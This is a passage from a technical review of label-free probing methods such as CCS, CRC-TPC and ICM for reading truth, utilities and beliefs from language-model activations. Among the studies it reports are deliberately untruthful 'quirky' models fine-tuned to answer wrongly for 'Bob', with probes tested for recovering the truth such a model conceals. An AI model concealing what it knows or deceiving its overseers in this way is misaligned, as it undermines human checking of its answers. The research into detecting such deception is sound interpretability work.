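Second, the readout depended on the character the model was playing. By default, it scored responses to harmless requests 4.5 points higher than responses to harmful ones. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful responses scored 1.2 points higher. A search for utilities therefore has the same problem with simulated characters as a search for truth. A good readout might show what the current character prefers. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of separate preferences shared by all the characters.

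### Conserved quantities

Hänni's last example is a network trained to predict how a physical system will change. Energy and momentum stay the same over time but differ between systems. The contrast pair is therefore the same system at two moments, and the residual is the change in the readout's value between them. A variance term excludes readouts that give the same value for every system.

Suppose a 1 kg ball moving at 3 metres per second hits an identical ball at rest, and all the motion passes to the second ball:

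| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First ball's velocity | 3 | 0 |
| Total momentum | 3 | 3 |
| Total kinetic energy | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Energy plus twice the momentum | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| First ball's mass | 1 | 1 |

The property excludes velocity but not the combination in the fourth row. Hänni expected this problem and proposed looking for several uncorrelated readouts at once, which might at least recover the set of all such combinations. The ball's mass is another distractor if it varies between systems, but a researcher could exclude it by giving every system the same balls.

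### Which properties narrow the search?

Every property in these examples leaves some freedom, even with unlimited tuples:

| Concept | Property | What else satisfies it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Items have different scores | The same scores in any order | Tested without labels |
| Syntax | Matching words have matching differences | Anything else that word replacement preserves | Tested with generated sentences |
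| Up | Rotating the picture rotates the arrow | Any other direction in the picture | Proposed |
| Game value | Opposite for the two players | Cubed values, or a count of pieces | Proposed |
| Search | Current value equals the best option's | Any values in the same order | Proposed |
| Utility | A lottery has the average utility of its outcomes | The expected amount of anything | Tested on answers, with probes fitted to choices |
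| Conserved quantity | No change over time | Combinations, or fixed traits such as mass | Proposed |

An equation that includes a known number, such as an angle or a probability, rules out more distortions than one that only requires two values to be opposite or different. The ranking losses are among the least restrictive in the table, but they still produced useful probes. The prompt named the quantity to rank by, which probably did more to select the right feature than the loss did.

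In the syntax experiment, the researchers knew that a word's identity is much more prominent in ordinary activations than its grammatical role, so they wrote tuples that changed the words and kept the roles. A property is most useful when its tuples separate the intended concept from the most prominent alternative in this way. This is harder for utilities because researchers often don't know what the alternatives are. For now, the model's choices are a more direct way to distinguish utilities from those alternatives.

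## What a successful readout establishes about the network

Suppose a search returns a readout that has a low loss on new pairs and also sorts labelled statements correctly. This result supports some claims about the network much better than others:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | Compare the readout with random probes and with a probe fitted to labels |
| The information is prominent | Search for it without labels |
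| The readout tracks the intended concept, not something correlated with it | Try it on new kinds of input, including some where a rival feature gives different answers |
| The network uses the information | Change the activations and see what the network does |

The claims get stronger down the table, but the last can be true of a network even when the third is false. For example, if a network's answers were based on popular opinion, changing its activations along the direction for popular opinion would change its output, but a readout of that direction still wouldn't track truth.

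### Random probes, supervised probes and random networks

Random probes give the baseline accuracy, which can be as high as 75% on easy datasets. A probe of the same form fitted to labels shows how much information such a readout can extract, so its accuracy serves as the upper bound.

Another check is to test the probe on a network with random weights. The network's activations still depend on the sentence, so a powerful enough probe could identify each statement and return a memorised answer. Bao and colleagues ruled this out for their probes, which did little better than chance on such a network.

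Even so, the network may have no use for what a probe decodes, as with the XOR of "Alice" and "not" in Llama 2.

A successful supervised probe doesn't show that a feature is prominent, because labels can lead the probe to a faint one. CCS and CRC-TPC favour features that vary strongly within pairs, so when one of them finds truth, truth is probably among the larger differences in those activations. Whether it is depends on the prompts as well as the network, as an experiment with deliberately untruthful models shows.

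### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models make up the Quirky Models benchmark and answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob".

Bob's mistakes are systematic. In addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 23 + 45 is 78. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he bases his answer on whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

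On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe fitted to those prompts could be tracking either one. Bob's prompts separate the two. In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check only easy answers and the model is untruthful about hard ones.

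They scored each probe by the share of a gap that it recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to correct answers on Alice's prompts. For hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 recovers half of the gap.

| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
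|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CRC-TPC | 66% | 54% |

The first five methods are supervised, while CCS and CRC-TPC used labels only to choose the sign. The fairest comparison is with the probes in the first two rows, because they used the same kind of activations. CCS and CRC-TPC recovered about 20 percentage points less than those probes.

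The activations contained the missing information. A probe fitted to correct answers on Bob's own prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so the models represented the truth almost as clearly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly.

These results depend on the choice of layer. Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer on Bob's prompts, but probes in later layers sometimes switched to the model's wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose AUROC was at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to the best layer's AUROC. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. This rule needs labels for Alice's prompts but not for Bob's.

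One advantage of CCS and CRC-TPC was that they rarely switched to the model's wrong answers. Their scores on Alice's easy questions were a good guide to their scores on Bob's hard ones, whereas supervised probes that did well on Alice's questions had less predictable scores on Bob's.

This advantage doesn't come from using unlabelled data. When Mallen and colleagues fitted the two methods to all the prompts, including Bob's, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap and CRC-TPC 36%. This is probably because mixing the prompts adds other features that also reverse within pairs, such as whether an answer fits Bob's rule.

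Mixing ten or more wordings of the questions reduced performance even more. On Mistral 7B, the share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, and CRC-TPC fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, so the model still represented the answers, but the label-free methods largely failed to find them. When every wording ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52% and CRC-TPC 64%. How prominent truth is in a network can therefore depend on the prompts.

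The quirky models provide good evidence that a readout can track something other than the model's next answer, but they don't show that truth is the only thing a readout can track this way. Probes fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts also didn't switch to the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts. Some of Bob's rules are simple properties of the text, such as whether it contains "not", which a network might represent regardless of who is named in the prompt.

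The models had also learned about the world before anyone taught them Bob's mistakes. Most experiments used fine-tuning that changes few parameters, though full fine-tuning gave broadly similar results. Mallen and colleagues point out a harder case they didn't test, in which a model never tracks the truth when it answers, but is wrong only on questions people can't check.

### What happens when other sentences come first

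A statement usually follows other text. Schouten and colleagues studied how that text affects truth probes. In each prompt, they labelled a premise, such as "December is during the winter for New York", as correct or incorrect, and then gave a hypothesis, such as "In New York, days are shortest in December".

A coherent readout could respond to a premise in several ways. If it reflects how the network would judge the hypothesis without the premise, adding the premise shouldn't change its value. If it reflects what the text says is true, affirming a premise should raise the value of a hypothesis the premise supports, and denying it should not. If it reflects the network's own judgement of the premise, its value should be the same whether the text affirms or denies the premise.

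The table gives average values from an earlier version of the study. The probe is contrast-consistent reflection, the stable variant of CCS, fitted to Llama 2 7B on prompts with affirmed premises. The average value was about 0.5 when the prompt had no premise.

| Premise | EntailmentBank | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the hypothesis, affirmed | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Supports the hypothesis, denied | 0.54 | 0.79 |
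| Contradicts the hypothesis, denied | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Contradicts the hypothesis, affirmed | 0.18 | 0.19 |

On the science questions in EntailmentBank, the readout mostly followed the prompt, and denying a premise removed nearly all of its effect. On the picture descriptions in SNLI, denial made almost no difference. If the prompt said that "Four children are playing in some water" was an incorrect description, the readout would still tend to rate "The children are wet" as true. The network has no access to the picture, so this can't reflect independent knowledge of whether the description is correct. More likely, the word "incorrect" had little effect on how the network processed the description.

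The readout also reacted to irrelevant text in a way that a readout of the network's beliefs shouldn't. Schouten and colleagues replaced each premise with random letters or with an unrelated premise and measured how far the readout moved in either direction. Random letters moved it about 55% as far as the real premise, and unrelated premises moved it 67–79% as far. For probes fitted to hypotheses without premises, irrelevant text often had as large an effect as the real premise.

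In Llama 2 7B, the probes' outputs depended on relevant premises at every layer where they did better than chance on EntailmentBank. The probes therefore didn't isolate a fixed record of what the network represents as true regardless of the text. In the later layers of the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B, the readout depended more on whether the text called a premise correct than it did in the untuned version, which suggests that the tuned model is more likely to treat what the text says as true.

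In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one reason a network might develop a truth direction that responds to context. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false, and a linear truth feature emerged. Earlier statements in this data indicate how reliable later ones will be, so telling true from false helps the model predict what comes next.

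In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) asked whether context also changes the direction itself. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for a false answer from those for a true one, with and without context, and measured the angle between the two differences. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and closer together in the middle layers, but never coincided.

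It is less clear that these differences represent truth, because the true and false prompts for a statement also differ in whether they tell the model to support or refute it. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both differences and leave the angle between them unchanged. The measurements would therefore be the same if the differences represented only the instruction to support or refute.

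### The direction for reading and the direction for changing

Testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing the feature, and the direction that reads it best may be the wrong one for changing it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem distinguish two directions. The direction n is perpendicular to the boundary that separates activations for true statements from those for false ones, and t is the direction in which activations move when a statement changes from false to true. The two coincide if the network stores its other features at right angles to truth, and can differ otherwise.

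Suppose a toy network has two activations. A true statement adds (1, 0) to them and a false one adds (−1, 0), so t = (1, 0). Formal wording adds (2, 2) and informal wording adds (−2, −2).

| Statement | Activations | Read along t = (1, 0) | Read along n = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, informal | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, formal | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, informal | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

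Reading along t gives two wrong answers because formality also affects the first activation. Reading along n cancels out formality and makes every answer correct.

For an intervention, t is a better choice than n. Subtracting (2, 0) from the activations of the true, formal statement gives (1, 2), the same activations the network computes for a false, formal one. Moving along n far enough to change the reading from 1 to −1 gives (2, 3), the activations of a false statement that is more formal than the original, so any change in the network's behaviour might be a response to the added formality.

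Logistic regression searches for a direction like n. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one gives (2, 0), which points along t because formality is unrelated to truth in this data. If most of the true statements were formal, the difference would include formality too.

### Changing the activations

Mallen and colleagues intervened on their quirky models by replacing activations h with a mirror image:

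h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w,

where μ is the average and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If an activation list was 3 units above the average along w, this puts it 3 units below and leaves everything at right angles to w alone. They then checked whether the model still gave Bob's answers on Bob's prompts.

Changes along difference-in-means directions affected the output much more than changes along directions from logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis, as the toy example would suggest. In early layers, changes along any direction made the output erratic, probably because they produced activations unlike any the network normally computes. The middle layers were the best place to decode truth, but changes there had fairly small effects, so good decoding at a layer doesn't guarantee that changes at that layer will affect the output much.

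Schouten and colleagues measured an effect inside the network. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they moved the activations of affirmed premises along a direction towards "false", then used the same direction to read the hypothesis that followed. The values read for supported hypotheses fell and those for contradicted hypotheses rose, by up to about 10 percentage points.

The two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite ways, so the network did not simply copy the change forward to the next sentence. A more serious alternative is that the change garbled the premise, which would also pull high values down and low values up. But changes of the same size had less effect along the logistic regression direction than along the difference in means or the label-free direction. The direction of the change therefore mattered, though a comparison with random directions would make this more certain.

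The experiment supports the view that the network uses these directions when it makes inferences, but doesn't show how much they contribute to the model's answers. Maiya and colleagues saw almost no change in models' answers after removing a CRC-TPC direction, but the information may have remained along other directions.

### When is a readout reading a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. They start from the idea that a belief should guide what a system does and help explain why it succeeds. They leave open whether language models have any states that qualify.

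Accuracy applies only to questions the network ought to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend using settled facts, just as someone learning to interpret an unknown language would start with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. CCS does well by this standard on its better datasets. But on settled facts, "true" and "accepted by the scientific community" have almost the same answers, so accuracy can't show which of the two the readout tracks.

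A coherent readout should give values that roughly obey the laws of probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value. The readout should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or". Negation is the only logical operation CCS optimises for, and in Llama 2 70B its probes usually failed to transfer between simple and compound sentences. Random letters affected Schouten and colleagues' probes, which is also a failure of coherence.

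The third standard, uniformity, requires the same readout to work across subjects. A readout would fail this standard if the direction for truth about cities were reversed for truth about animals. The transfer results from Burns and colleagues may not rule out such a reversal, given how they chose the direction's sign. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds. A network could track truth differently for each subject, but a researcher who didn't know where to look for each one couldn't read the network's beliefs on a new question.

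The last standard is that the network uses the state as a belief. Suppose the network recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If an intervention makes the network represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something else.

It is harder to test whether a network uses a representation as a belief than whether it uses one for grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". With beliefs, the effect to expect from a change depends on the model's goal. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave very differently.

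In a recent study, Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI, such as to help others or to exploit them. They then applied their truth direction, fitted to the original model on unrelated statements, to each copy. The account a copy had learned scored as truer along this direction than the competing ones, and the result held when the researchers negated the claims. When asked, the copies also gave answers that agreed with the accounts they had learned.

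The direction therefore worked on a new subject, and negating a claim changed its value sensibly, which is evidence for uniformity and some coherence. Familiarity with the claims explains this less well, since it would tend to raise the values of their negations too. But these readings don't show that the copies used the direction when they decided how to treat people.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no standard is enough alone. Combining them excludes many distractors, but a feature for what an educated person would say could still meet all four. It would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and available for any subject, and a model trained on human text would probably use it. This might be acceptable to Herrmann and Levinstein, who ask whether it is useful to treat a state as a belief, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the model internally represents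 the educated person as wrong.

### Labels that predict each other

Another way to find a concept without labeled data is to use the model's own predictions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, rather than for a direction in the activations.

Each example ends with a statement such as "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False". For a set of labels D, the score is

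U(D) = α Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

P is the probability that the model assigns label yᵢ to example xᵢ after reading the other examples with their labels. α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same maths problem, both labelled "True".

Suppose there are four examples. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the sum of logarithms is −0.42. If it gives each one 0.6, the sum is −2.04. The researchers start by multiplying this sum by α = 50, which gives −21 and −102. A contradiction lowers the score by only a point or two, so the score depends mostly on predictability.

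Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
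5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced and compared the result with CCS on three tasks. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B version for the others. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct; in TruthfulQA, whether an answer is true; and in Alpaca, which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

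| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The existing labels are the benchmarks' correct answers for the first two tasks and one person's judgement per example for Alpaca. ICM came close to the correct answers and did better than the individual judgements. It also guessed which of two blog posts a man wrote with about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people.

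ICM outperforms CCS by a large margin, even though the researchers chose the best layer and sign for CCS. But CCS fits a linear probe and leaves the network unchanged, while ICM fine-tunes the network, so some of the difference may come from fine-tuning and not from better labels.

As with CCS, the logical rule contributed less than one might expect. Removing it made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but it was essential on Alpaca, because without it the search nearly always gave every example the same label.

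### Does ICM escape the identification problem?

ICM avoids the simplest version of the problem, in which labels assigned by coin toss can satisfy negation consistency perfectly. One coin toss can't be predicted from the others, so the model would give each label a probability of about 0.5, and the set would get a low score. The choice between a set of labels and its reverse is also less arbitrary than in CCS, because the model already associates "True" and "False" with their ordinary meanings. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

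Mutual predictability favours a single concept that the model understands well, but that concept doesn't have to be truth. The paper presents mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many prominent features are logically consistent. However, many of those features are also predictable from examples. A model that can imitate a flat-Earth believer could infer from a few labels that the believer is supplying them, then predict the rest with confidence. Popular opinion and political leaning would pass the test for the same reason.

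One of the paper's experiments shows that ICM can miss a concept that isn't prominent in the model. The researchers made pairs of poems and defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt was only a question about which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, even though the better poem is easy to pick once someone has noticed the pattern. The search presumably settled on the model's ordinary concept of a good poem.

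Another experiment compared ICM's labels with an equally accurate set made by adding random errors to correct labels. The model did much better when it learned from ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that these labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are partly systematic, and learning from its labels would reinforce any difference between the model's concept and the intended one.

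A direct test would use examples on which truth and a well-understood alternative property disagree, as Bob's prompts do for the quirky models. Canavan and colleagues' results suggest caution, because prompting a model for answers about political claims was no safer than probing it.

ICM also provides little evidence about where a network represents a concept. A researcher could find a direction by fitting a probe to the labels ICM produces, but would then have to run the same transfer and intervention tests as for any other supervised probe.
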